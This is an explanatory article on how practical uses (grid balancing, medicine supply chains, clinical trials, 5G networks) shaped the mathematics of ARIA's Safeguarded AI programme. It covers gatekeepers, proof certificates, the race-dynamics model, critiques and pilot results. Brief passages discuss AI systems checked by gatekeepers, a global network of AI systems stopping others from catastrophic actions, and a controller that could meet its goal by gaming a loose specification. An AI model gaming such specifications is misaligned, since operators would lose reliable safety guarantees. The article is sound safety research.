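# How Practical Uses Shaped the Mathematics of ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

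## Why the programme wanted practical uses (2023 to early 2024)

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that Parliament created to fund speculative science and engineering. Its aim is to provide mathematical guarantees of safety for AI systems that act in the world, such as one that runs part of an electricity grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million for the programme over four years and compared the intended assurances with those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. He later became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

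An ARIA programme develops from an "opportunity space", a short statement of beliefs about a neglected field. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2023), Dalrymple wrote that testing would be too unreliable to certify AI systems able to exploit situations beyond human experience. He thought mathematical proof might do better if people could build models of the world good enough to prove things about. By his count, fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods.

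Readers had already doubted an earlier version of his plan. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one reviewer found it implausible that anyone could use this approach to build and run even a provably safe robot factory. Practical uses were partly a reply to such doubts, because a working system in one narrow field would be harder to dismiss than a theory about every field.

### How a gatekeeper works

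In February 2024, Dalrymple (2024) set out the plan for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. He proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within limits that have been checked against a model of its surroundings. He wanted it because testers can try only a sample of situations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if conditions on the road change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

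A household hot-water tank with an AI controller is enough to show the steps.

1. *Model the surroundings.* People, with AI assistants, write a world model: a mathematical description of the possible states of a system and how they change. For the tank the state is the water temperature. The heater raises it by at most one degree a minute, incoming cold water lowers it, and the sensor is wrong by at most one degree.
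2. *State the specification.* This is a formal statement of acceptable behaviour, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. Here, the chance that the water passes 60 degrees in any year must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. *Search for a proof.* Suppose the controller reads the sensor every minute and keeps the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 57 or more. Whenever the heater is on, the reading was below 57, so the water was below 58 and cannot reach 59 before the next reading. Whenever the heater is off, the water gets no warmer. Water that starts below 59 degrees therefore stays below 59.
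4. *Check it.* The AI system hands over that argument as a proof certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. The program does not need to know how the AI system found the argument, or to trust it.
5. *Deploy.* The operator switches the controller on only after the check succeeds.

The probability in the guarantee comes from the sensor. If the sensor's error exceeds one degree in no more than one year in 20,000, the argument fails no more often than that, and the tank meets its specification. The guarantee covers only the tank as modelled. If a plumber fits a stronger heater, the water becomes dangerous even though the proof is still correct. This is why Dalrymple wanted operators to keep comparing incoming data with the model's assumptions.

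In his full version, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) do much of the work at every stage, while people audit each change to the world model and groups of stakeholders deliberate over the specification. His sample specification allows the AI controller at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The proof has to hold for every starting condition that the modellers consider plausible, and there are usually infinitely many.

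### Three areas, three doubts

Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas and matched each to something a sceptic might say.

| Area | The sceptic's claim | The intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications, plus a proof checker |
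| TA2, machine learning | Training AI to meet such a specification would not be competitive | A controller, in simulation, that has proven limits on risk and outperforms uncertified rivals |
| TA3, applications | Even if it worked, nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in production |

TA1 included the theory teams, TA1.1, which had to define the languages for models, specifications and proofs. TA3, which ARIA has called TA2 since 2026, had the most practical task. However good the proofs were, the economy might still adopt ordinary AI, and only customers could show whether it would.

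### Four operating problems

The thesis named four candidates for an early demonstration: balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and allocating beams and subchannels in 5G mobile networks. Dalrymple described each in little more than a line. ARIA's later lists of tasks add some detail, and common practice in each industry supplies the rest.

A grid operator decides which power stations run, how much they generate, and when batteries charge or discharge. Demand, wind, sunshine and equipment faults are all uncertain. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, defines stability as keeping voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes of this kind. If voltage or frequency moves outside those limits, one failure can set off others until a whole region loses power.

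Dalrymple (2025) explained in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that grid operators do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they pay for spare plant to run at part load and keep fossil-fuel stations ready while renewable energy goes to waste. He put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year, whereas ARIA's launch statement had given £7 billion for 2022/3. Even on the lower figure, a 5% saving would be worth £150 million a year. Operators would therefore pay for a proof that a smaller margin is still safe, which makes the grid the clearest of the four cases.

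Supply chain planners decide how much stock to hold, which warehouse receives it and which route the delivery van takes, despite uncertain demand and late shipments. Failure usually means waste or an empty shelf, but for a medicine it can mean an untreated patient, so the definition of failure can differ greatly even when the lorries and warehouses are the same. When ARIA listed vaccine and drug supply as a separate use in August 2024, it asked for specifications based on public health outcomes, not on profits.

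Clinical trials are a more unusual case, because people run them to reduce uncertainty. The organisers decide how many patients to recruit and where, which treatment or dose each receives, and whether to alter or stop the trial as results arrive. They do not know whether the drug works, who will suffer side effects or how many patients will drop out. A trial can fail by injuring its participants or by reaching the wrong answer, so a specification that covered only physical harm would be incomplete.

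A 5G base station has many small antennas. Beamforming means timing their signals so that they reinforce one another in the direction of a particular phone, and a subchannel is a slice of the available radio frequencies. Software has to allocate beams and subchannels in real time while people move about, buildings block signals and demand jumps. If it fails, connections drop or, in an emergency, the network overloads. Dalrymple's stated objective for this use was to save transmitter energy, which is not really a safety goal, and of the four uses, the case for requiring a proof is weakest here.

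### The economic argument

Revenue mattered to Dalrymple because he feared a race in which companies or states, worried that rivals might do so first, would deploy powerful AI without guarantees. A slower and safer path would attract them only if it brought in some revenue along the way and did not take too long. The thesis set two thresholds. Guaranteed systems should capture more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI, and they should make it safe to release the full potential of advanced AI within 15 years.

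Dalrymple (2024), in an appendix to *Safeguarded AI*, derived the reasoning from a game with two players, each of whom chooses the safe path or the mainstream one. An accident is worth 0 to everyone, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. The safe path lowers the chance of an accident but earns only a fraction *a* of the mainstream value for *T* years, after which the restriction ends. With future income discounted by a factor *g* each year, the share of value that survives is

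*g*<sup>*T*</sup> + *a*(1 − *g*<sup>*T*</sup>).

Dalrymple took *g* from an American interest rate of 5.33%. For a successful programme, he assumed a *T* of 10 years and an *a* of 16.9%, which leaves about 66% of the value.

If the delay is long and the returns are low, the players do not want to cooperate. In a middle range they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from restraint but each would gain more by breaking it. With a short delay and higher returns, the game becomes a "stag hunt", in which each does best to show restraint if the other does. Dalrymple placed current opinion at a 30-year delay and 3% returns, and hoped a successful programme would move it to 13 years and 6%.

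A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, immediately objected to the 5% figure, calling it a "95% safety tax". The commenter doubted that it would tempt anyone and suggested that the plan would need worldwide enforcement. The "95%" label overstates the loss, which in the model ends after *T* years. At exactly 15 years and 5%, the formula still leaves about 49% of the value. The worry about enforcement is harder to answer. In a stag hunt, racing is still the best choice if others race, so better returns make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

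These figures are modelling assumptions, not forecasts. Nobody measured the 3% or the 30 years, and the appendix justifies even odds of an accident only as the "least confident" choice. Commercial success also matters less in the formula than the thesis's emphasis on it might suggest. Cutting the delay from 15 years to 10, with returns still at 5%, raises the surviving value from 49% to about 62%. Quadrupling returns to 20%, with the delay still at 15 years, raises it only to about 57%.

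### Choosing a use

The thesis listed seven criteria for a suitable application. The first, scalability, asked for one problem that comes in five sizes:

- almost trivial;
- solvable by analysis, but tricky;
- of practical interest, but routine for existing methods;
- at the limit of what seems practical today;
- so large that solving it would transform the field.

A grid's size might be its number of generators and lines. Researchers could begin with a network small enough to check by hand and find out where their methods failed.

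"Known in principle" excluded problems whose main difficulty is unsettled science or a quantity that nobody can measure well. Dalrymple wanted problems that were hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". Power grids meet this criterion easily. A clinical trial meets it only if the modellers describe how the trial is run and treat the drug's unknown biology as an uncertainty. "Predictable in principle" excluded systems in which small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Weather is the textbook example. Yet Dalrymple's own longer list of areas to explore included weather prediction, as well as research planning, which depends on discoveries that nobody has made, so he evidently meant the criteria as guidance rather than strict requirements.

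The other criteria were more commercial. Lack of reliability should be what holds back automation in the field. The data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it. Operators should already have some method, however costly or rough, to compare a new one against. The potential benefit should be large.

The documents differ on how much value a use had to offer. The thesis criterion was hundreds of millions of pounds a year, while ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: TA3 Applications* (2024), the call for proposals of 7 August, asked for a total value in the billions. These figures are compatible, because the first is annual and the second is a total. £300 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 5%, is worth £6 billion today. The thesis also used a present value in the billions when describing the final demonstration. However, the thesis criterion covered the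 value of mastering automated control over the whole phenomenon, by any means, while the August criterion covered only what Safeguarded AI could earn in the field. In the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann returned to hundreds of millions a year.

### Users before tools

Dalrymple first planned to open the TA3 call last, once the other areas had something to apply. Critics of the February thesis questioned whether the tools would be applicable at all, so he moved the call to second place to let applications teams supply requirements and tests while others were still designing the tools. Under the old order, ARIA might have discovered a mismatch between the mathematics and a customer's problem only after paying for work on both.

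ARIA still put theory first because, as it explained in *Safeguarded AI: TA1.1 Theory* (2024), the call of 11 April, most of the thesis depended on whether the theorists could make headway. ARIA said in that call that the TA3 call would follow in May, but it didn't open until August, ten weeks after the deadline for theory proposals. The theorists therefore applied before ARIA had chosen any applications teams, and had to rely on ARIA's own view of what grids, networks and trials would require.

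## What the uses demanded of the mathematics (April 2024)

In the theory call, ARIA asked for one modelling framework that could describe electrical transmission lines, radio beamforming channels, the movement of physical goods, the spread of epidemics, and delays in connected business processes. The first three match uses named in the thesis, and the other two come from Dalrymple's longer list of areas to explore. The call's list omits clinical trials, the remaining original use.

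ARIA offered the theory teams up to £3.5 million for the first year, split across 10 to 16 awards, and estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026. Each applicant was to take on one problem that might prove critical, and was not expected to build the whole framework. Applicants had to say in advance what would count as a solution, precisely enough that a computer proof assistant could in principle check it. In the second phase, a lead author would turn the results into a dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages.

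### The kinds of model

ARIA listed more than twenty kinds of mathematical model and wanted the language to cover many, if not all, of them. Four families show the range.

| Family | What the modeller writes down | A use it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | How fast each quantity changes, given the current values | The frequency of a grid, which falls when demand exceeds generation |
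| Markov decision processes | The possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state | Deciding how much stock to reorder |
| Petri nets | Tokens, and the steps that use them up and create new ones: an order ships only when it has both an approval token and a stock token | Delays in business processes |
| Hybrid systems | A set of equations for each mode, and rules for jumping between modes | A grid before and after a generator trips, meaning that it suddenly disconnects |

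Only the pairing of Petri nets with business delays comes from ARIA. The other pairings are inferences from common engineering practice, and one use may need several kinds of model. A clinical trial that changes doses as results arrive would fit a Markov decision process, but that too is an inference.

The thesis illustrates why models from different fields should connect with the example of a lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. Suppose a health agency models the epidemic with differential equations while the grid operator uses a hybrid system. If the two models are written in unrelated languages, someone has to transfer the forecasts by hand, and a proof checker cannot verify an argument that spans both.

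### What the language had to handle

A grid operator knows roughly how often a type of generator fails, so probability describes that risk reasonably well. Probability is a poor fit for an attack on a substation, because the modeller can list what an attacker might do but can't reliably say how likely each action is. This kind of uncertainty is called nondeterminism, and a proof has to hold for every possibility on the list. ARIA also asked for partiality, which covers cases where a model or program gives no answer, for example because control software never finishes its calculation.

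ARIA suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a baseline for combining probability with nondeterminism. If engineers know only that a generator trips with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003, the credal set contains every distribution that gives a trip a probability in that range.

Combining randomness with nondeterminism is awkward because the order of events can matter. Suppose a coin lands at random and a nondeterministic adversary calls heads or tails. The adversary is right half the time if it calls first, but can be right every time if it sees the coin first. In an ordinary probabilistic program, a programmer can swap two unrelated steps without changing the result, but the methods in ARIA's thesis for combining the different kinds of uncertainty do not allow this. At ARIA's first programme workshop, in December 2023, participants asked whether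 anyone could find a method that allowed such swaps.

Size is another difficulty, since nobody can write a model of a national grid in one piece. ARIA wanted three ways to join smaller models:

- A system can switch between modes, as a grid does when a generator trips.
- Two systems can run side by side and agree at their boundary. The power leaving one region through a cable must equal the power entering the next, apart from losses.
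- One system's behaviour can set the parameters of another, as when a lockdown changes electricity demand.

The joined-up model may still be too large to prove anything about, so modellers need to simplify it safely. They might replace a street of 200 houses with a single load that varies between a minimum and a maximum. This is sound if the range includes every combined load the houses could draw, because a proof about the single load then covers the houses too. ARIA also wanted approximations with a known maximum error. If the grid frequency in a simplified model can be wrong by up to 0.05 hertz, the proof has to show that the modelled frequency stays at least 0.05 hertz inside the real limits.

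Different parts of a system suit different proofs, and ARIA asked for at least two kinds of certificate. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative wherever the system starts, positive wherever it is unsafe, and unable to rise through zero as the system runs, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A branch-and-bound certificate splits the possibilities into smaller cases until each is easy to check, which suits decisions such as which power stations to switch on. Dalrymple hoped to combine such methods, using logical arguments to divide an unlimited range of states into finitely many pieces and a numerical certificate to settle each piece.

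The controller might be a neural network, so the language had to represent a network of 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. It also had to represent controllers with several parts, such as the simplex architecture. In one version, an advanced controller runs the system, and before each action a checker confirms that a simpler backup could return the system to safety after that action. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The backup can be inefficient as long as it is safe, and nobody has to prove anything about the advanced controller's inner workings.

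Real systems also keep changing. One grid task in the thesis was keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. If each new panel meant repeating the whole proof, the proof would always be out of date. ARIA therefore asked for version control in which a small change to one component would require only small changes to the full model and its certificates.

### A worked guarantee for a grid

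Dalrymple gave a general form for the statements that certificates should prove. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*l*(θ) ≤ P(*B* at time *t*<sub>1</sub> | *A* at time *t*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ *u*(θ), for every θ in Θ.

The vertical bar means "given that". *A* might be "a generator has just tripped", and *B* might be "the frequency has left its safe band". θ describes a particular case, including details such as which generator tripped and how windy it was, and Θ is the set of all cases the proof must cover. The lower limit *l*, the upper limit *u* and the two times can differ from case to case.

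His sample safety limit of 10<sup>-4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000, compares the controller with doing nothing, so the modeller has to run the model twice with the same faults and weather, once with the controller acting and once without. This comparison could be too lenient for a grid, because if doing nothing would cause a blackout, a controller that caused an identical blackout would pass.

The following invented example leaves out that comparison. The specification is that, in any given hour, the probability that the frequency leaves its safe band must be at most 0.0001. Engineers have established three things:

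- A generator trips in a given hour with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003.
- If it trips, the frequency leaves the band with a probability of at most 0.02.
- If it does not trip, that probability is at most 0.00001.

If the probability of a trip is *p*, the total risk is at most

0.02*p* + 0.00001(1 − *p*).

This rises with *p*, so the worst case is *p* = 0.003. The risk is then at most 0.00006 + 0.00001, or about 0.00007, and the controller passes.

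Suppose the engineers have poorer fault records and can justify an upper limit no lower than 0.006 for the probability of a trip. The worst case becomes about 0.00013 and the proof fails, even though the controller and generator are unchanged. For the proof to succeed, the engineers would need to bring the limit down to about 0.0045. Better data could therefore restore the guarantee as effectively as a better controller.

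Joining areas together causes a different problem. Suppose the grid has ten areas, each with the original bounds, and the limit of 0.0001 applies to the whole grid. The probability that at least one area leaves its band is at most the sum of the ten risks, 0.0007, which is seven times the limit. The true figure may be lower, for example if the same storms cause most of the trouble everywhere, but ten separate proofs cannot show that. Assuming the areas fail independently would still give a bound of almost 0.0007.

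The local proofs may also depend on one another. The figure of 0.02 might hold only if a neighbouring area can send spare power, and the proof for that area might assume the same help in return. Participants at the December 2023 workshop raised this problem under the name "global safety from local safety". They wondered whether it was related to rely/guarantee reasoning, in which each component is proved to behave in a certain way as long as the others meet stated conditions.

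### How far the uses explain the requirements

These requirements may not have come from grid operators or any other users, though a grid operator would recognise the difficulty behind each of them. ARIA had no applications teams when it published the theory call. It wrote that test problems from such teams might one day let it measure how many problems a theory could handle, but called such measures "speculative at this stage". In the meantime, it would judge the theory teams partly by a twice-yearly survey in which researchers across the programme rated one another's contributions.

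The research questions were written before the call. ARIA drafted five before the December 2023 workshop: how to store models so that people can edit and merge them, how to unify several diagram languages, how to compose hybrid systems that behave randomly, how to prove limits on their probabilities, and how to combine the different kinds of uncertainty. Participants added seven more. None of the twelve mentions a grid, a phone network, a supply chain or a trial. The opportunity-space document, which Dalrymple (2023) published on 23 November, already cited *Towards a research program on compositional world-modeling*.

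ARIA's choice of guests for a later workshop supports the same conclusion. According to the *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024), ARIA built the guest list around applied category theory, which uses the mathematics of how structures fit together. It listed formal verification, AI safety and machine learning as fields it wanted links to, but not power engineering or logistics.

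ARIA also wanted general mathematics for a reason that went well beyond the practical uses. The "most ambitious goal" in the theory call was a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophic risks. A global network of AI systems would use it to stop other AI systems, and one another, from taking catastrophic actions, and to reduce dangers such as pandemics and climate change. Such a model would have to describe both epidemics and power grids in one language, while a company that only wanted to run a grid more cheaply could use much less general mathematics.

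If ARIA had been concerned only with the grid, it would still have needed hybrid systems, nondeterminism, composition and sound simplification. But it could have dropped much of the list of more than twenty kinds of model, which includes multiplayer games and the type of model behind AI image generators. The practical uses therefore explain most of the individual requirements, while the demand for a single language probably comes more from the long-term plan. This is an inference, because ARIA did not rank its reasons.

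ARIA put more weight on how concisely the language could describe a system than on how much computation the description would need. That priority is reasonable for a proof that engineers complete before switching a controller on, but it fits the uses badly. A mobile network reallocates its beams in real time, so any check that runs alongside it has to be fast.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

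Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He wrote that models of the world are rough approximations and that engineers rarely have complete data on a system's starting conditions. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cited, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

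Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection by proposing that the guarantee account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved to meet its specification for *n* steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

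The grid example shows how much evidence this could require. The proof for one area gave a risk of 0.00007 against a limit of 0.0001, which leaves 0.00003 for errors in the model. The model could therefore be wrong in at most one hour in about 33,000, or roughly once in four years. To show this with 95% confidence from observation alone, engineers would need about 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, without an error. The grid would change in that time, so they would also have to rely on other evidence, such as physical laws and tests of components.

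Dalrymple and colleagues also replied that modellers can treat human behaviour as nondeterministic, so nobody has to predict what each person will do. They added that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. They also argued that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models of the world. This argument is weaker, because an AI system could predict the world well without giving people a model they can read and audit.

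Nora Ammann (2025), a co-author of that paper, continued the defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model must be true but need not be precise. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. She also rejected Dickson's suggestion that a guarantee must mean a failure rate of zero, since a proven upper limit of 1% is also a guarantee. The limit ARIA gave as an example was above zero.

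Ammann accepted that the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour does not dominate. She named electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and ruled out chatbots. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Dickson's hardest cases were new viruses and misinformation. His objection weakens the case for ARIA's long-term plan, which included pandemics, more than the case for using the approach on electrical grids.

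Even for a grid, a model can allow so much margin for error that it is useless. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be feasible and still tight enough to prove anything worthwhile. His worry applies to the invented grid, where raising the upper limit on trips from 0.003 to 0.006 makes the model more likely to be true but makes the proof fail. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, pointed out in response to the talk that engineers in every field already simplify a complicated world successfully, as chip designers do with their design rules.

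As an example of a useful simplification, Ammann cited a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose developers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot played well, but nobody had proved a limit on the error. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet.

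## Pilot projects and the theorists' response (August 2024 to spring 2026)

With the TA3 call of August 2024, ARIA aimed to collect requirements from people with first-hand knowledge of the practical problems and pass those requirements on to the theorists. ARIA offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects of 12 to 15 months, all to finish by the end of March 2026. It planned to pick two to four teams for a second phase worth a little over £8 million, and hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using one of the resulting systems in everyday work.

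The call had two tracks. Track 1 was for product developers, who would study a field and design a system for it. Track 2 was for customers, such as network operators, who would answer the developers' questions, supply data and comment on the developers' work.

The developers had to write their models and specifications by hand, or find existing ones, because the programme's AI tools would come later. Each team would order its models into a curriculum of test problems, from simple to realistic. ARIA said the specifications would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme, and promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to these problems. Its staff would meet each pilot team every quarter and put it in touch with other teams where necessary.

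ARIA chose the pilots using six criteria, including originality, feasibility and benefit to the UK. None of the criteria directly covered help for the theorists. Once a pilot had started, however, ARIA would judge a product developer partly on its ability to produce simplified test problems "to support the work in TA1.1".

ARIA left verified software out of the call, even though it considered the field "highly suitable" for a simple gatekeeper. A program is already a precise object, so proofs about it don't require a separate model of wires, lorries or patients. ARIA excluded the field because the AI community already saw such work as possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission was to change people's minds about what was possible. It wanted cyber-physical systems instead, though it later reversed this preference.

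### SAGEflex: a thousand homes on one network

Nine teams won funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One of them, SAGEflex, worked on the electricity grid. Thomas Morstyn, who leads Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab (PSAL), ran the project with the machine learning researcher Jakob Foerster.

Britain's plans for a net-zero grid involve connecting millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries within a decade. Small changes in when these devices draw power could do the work of several large power stations, but a control room could not calculate and send instructions to each one. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* proposes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own software agent. The agents train together in a simulation, then act on local information alone. Grid operators have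 not adopted the method because it has no safety guarantees. For example, if every home responds to a high price by exporting power at once, the voltage on the local network can rise too far.

The project aimed to create a curriculum of test problems, build a software platform for training and comparing agents, and extend that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper. The extension would also yield requirements for the gatekeeper's designers.

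Its main published result so far is a training method. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network. Each home had solar panels, ordinary demand and one device controlled by an agent: a battery in 334 homes, a heat pump in 333 and a small generator in 333. Each agent was a tiny neural network with eight inputs, including the time, the electricity price, the state of its device and the voltage at its own connection.

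1. *Simulate.* The agents run through a batch of 500 simulated days and choose, every 15 minutes, how much power their devices draw or supply.
2. *Calculate the voltages.* A physical model of the network gives the voltage at each point and shows how much each home's power contributed to any breach of the limits.
3. *Penalise breaches.* The researchers add a penalty for breaches to the cost of energy and equipment wear, and increase it while breaches continue.
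4. *Reuse the results.* Because the second step is slow, GradMAP updates the agents 80 times from each batch before simulating again.

Reusing old results is risky, since they describe the network as it was before the agents changed their behaviour. GradMAP therefore discourages large changes. If *a* is the power an agent chooses, *a*<sub>old</sub> is its choice in the simulation and *g* is the rate at which the penalised cost rises with *a*, then each update, slightly simplified, tries to minimise

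*ga* + (β/2)(*a* − *a*<sub>old</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The lowest value is at *a* = *a*<sub>old</sub> − *g*/β, so a larger β means a smaller step. This method needed 200 batches, compared with 1,200 for a version that repeated the physical calculation before every update. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation, and was three to five times faster than with that version.

The researchers used real records of household demand, sunshine and temperature, along with a British tariff whose prices change every half hour. Over a test month not used in training, the agents ran the homes for about 12% less than a simple baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it left every battery idle and ran every generator at full power, but GradMAP also had the lowest costs of the learning methods tested.

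| | Trained on cost alone | Trained with the voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for the day | $4,452 | $4,724 |
| Highest voltage (limit: 105% of nominal) | 108.6% | 105.95% |
| Largest breach, in percentage points | 3.6 | 0.95 |

The penalty cut the largest breach by almost three-quarters and added 6% to the cost. The voltage still went over the limit, so a gatekeeper with the specification "voltage stays between 95% and 105%" would have to reject these agents, because no valid proof could show that they meet it. GradMAP is good evidence that a thousand agents can learn to coordinate, but it does not provide the guarantee that operators lacked.

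Each agent has fewer than 200 adjustable numbers, so all of them together have fewer than 200,000. ARIA had asked the theorists to handle controllers with 100 million, so size is not the obstacle. The harder problem is that every home affects its neighbours' voltage. A central gatekeeper could check all 1,000 decisions together, but it would need the constant communication that SAGEflex was trying to avoid. A local check would need a way to combine guarantees about single homes into a proof about the whole electricity network.

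Zhou and colleagues also ran the method with 10 and 100 homes on other standard networks. They presented these runs as a test of scaling, but one problem in three sizes is close to what ARIA meant by a curriculum. The other key output on PSAL's list is a study of AI data centres, which could help steady the grid's frequency by limiting their processors' power in real time. Neither entry mentions a proof or a gatekeeper.

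### Supply chains, trials and mobile networks

HASH, a London software company, led SAILS, a pilot on medicine supply chains. Its researchers spent 2025 asking how planners make decisions. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies.

Much of the knowledge a world model would need existed only in people's heads. Planners corrected their software's forecasts by hand, kept important rules in spreadsheets and settled conflicts in meetings. Most wanted to see, approve and change an AI system's decisions, and did not want full automation soon. When they could not follow the system's reasoning, they often repeated the analysis themselves and so saved no time. HASH concluded that AI would probably have to start in a supporting role, even though a gatekeeper is most useful when an AI system chooses the actions.

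One of HASH's use cases was the transport of medicines that must stay cold. Suppose a vaccine has to remain between 2 and 8 degrees and its container is warming up. An AI controller could continue the journey, move the vaccine into cold storage, change the route or send a replacement. The world model would have to include the weather, journey times, the vaccine's tolerance of heat and the stock available elsewhere. HASH's safety criteria were that the system must:

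- never recommend an action that makes a temperature breach more likely;
- never allow delivery of a product that has failed, or that still needs an assessment after a breach;
- always detect breaches correctly and respond to them;
- never take stock from a higher-priority destination to supply a lower-priority one.

These rules are far more concrete than "keep patients safe", but a mathematician would still have to refine them. A sensor can fail, so "always detect" can only hold with some probability. The first rule also needs a baseline, because if the original road has closed and every available route carries a higher risk than the original plan, the controller has no permitted action.

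HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) names three partners at Oxford. Nobuko Yoshida studies the rules programs follow when they exchange messages, and Adrián Puerto Aubel works on Petri nets. David Parker helped create PRISM, a program that checks models of systems with random behaviour. With HASH, the three turned descriptions of supply chains into mathematical models. Yoshida and Parker also led a separate pilot on AI for business processes, where they planned to use PRISM to test automated decisions against safety benchmarks.

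Yoshida's group also worked on clinical trials. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs trials for drug developers, announced an ARIA award for a system that would recommend good practice to people designing a trial. The stated aims were to shorten preparation, cut costs and avoid errors. This is a narrower problem than the one on ARIA's list, optimising a trial as it runs. A design tool can leave the final decision to a researcher and need not change anyone's treatment as results arrive. The announcement gives no specification for the tool to meet.

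Net AI's pilot dealt with energy use in mobile networks, which was also the focus of the 5G example in the thesis. Energy savings are easy to measure, but a gatekeeper would need a further requirement, such as a limit on dropped connections, because a system could otherwise save energy by switching the transmitter off.

### What the theorists produced

ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards and eventually listed 22 projects. It later marked 15 as active and seven as closed. At least nine of the 22 titles use terms from category theory. Other projects concern probability, logic, neural networks or Petri nets. Radu Calinescu's ULTIMATE project at York is a general framework for modelling and verifying systems that behave randomly. No title mentions a grid, a supply chain, a trial or a phone network.

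Two of the category theorists worked on the difficulty that SAGEflex illustrates, which is how to prove something about a large system from proofs about its parts. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, started from a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1985. Each component has an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends out. For a machine that moves in steps, with state *s* and input *i*, engineers have to prove two things:

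- if *s* is safe and *i* meets the assumption, then the next state is safe;
- if *s* is safe, then the output meets the guarantee.

Capucci and Myers apply the same kind of test to the connections. The parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, must imply everything the parts assume about one another. If the parts and the connections all pass, the whole system passes.

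This addresses a worry raised at ARIA's 2023 workshop, that local proofs might depend on one another in a circle. For example, suppose each of two grid areas stays safe for the next minute as long as the other has 50 megawatts to spare, and each has 50 megawatts to spare whenever it is safe. If both are safe at noon, both have the spare power, so both are safe at 12:01. The same argument covers every later minute. The circle does no harm because each proof relies only on the other area's present condition.

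Under a second rule, a certificate for a simplified model also applies to the detailed system, provided the detailed system maps onto the model correctly. ARIA had asked for both abilities in its original call.

The new part of the paper concerns systems that change continuously. Engineers often show that such a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. For a pendulum with friction, energy almost does the job: it never rises, and the pendulum comes to rest. When there is an outside disturbance *a*, Capucci and Myers use a condition equivalent to

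d*V*/d*t* ≤ α(*a*) − κ(*V*),

where *V* is the Lyapunov function, α measures the disturbance, and κ is zero at zero and grows with *V*. Without a disturbance, *V* shrinks towards zero. With a limited disturbance, it eventually stays within a limit. Nobody has to solve the system's equations to check this.

Their worked example joins two stable systems in series, so that the first disturbs the second. Some invented numbers show the idea. Suppose that

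d*V*<sub>1</sub>/d*t* ≤ *a* − 2*V*<sub>1</sub> and d*V*<sub>2</sub>/d*t* ≤ *V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>.

Adding them gives a rate of at most *a* − (*V*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub>), so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the pair. The proof works because the first system settles quickly enough to offset its effect on the second, a condition Capucci and Myers describe as having "enough slack". If the second system received 3*V*<sub>1</sub> instead of *V*<sub>1</sub>, the plain sum would fail, and an engineer would have to give *V*<sub>1</sub> more weight.

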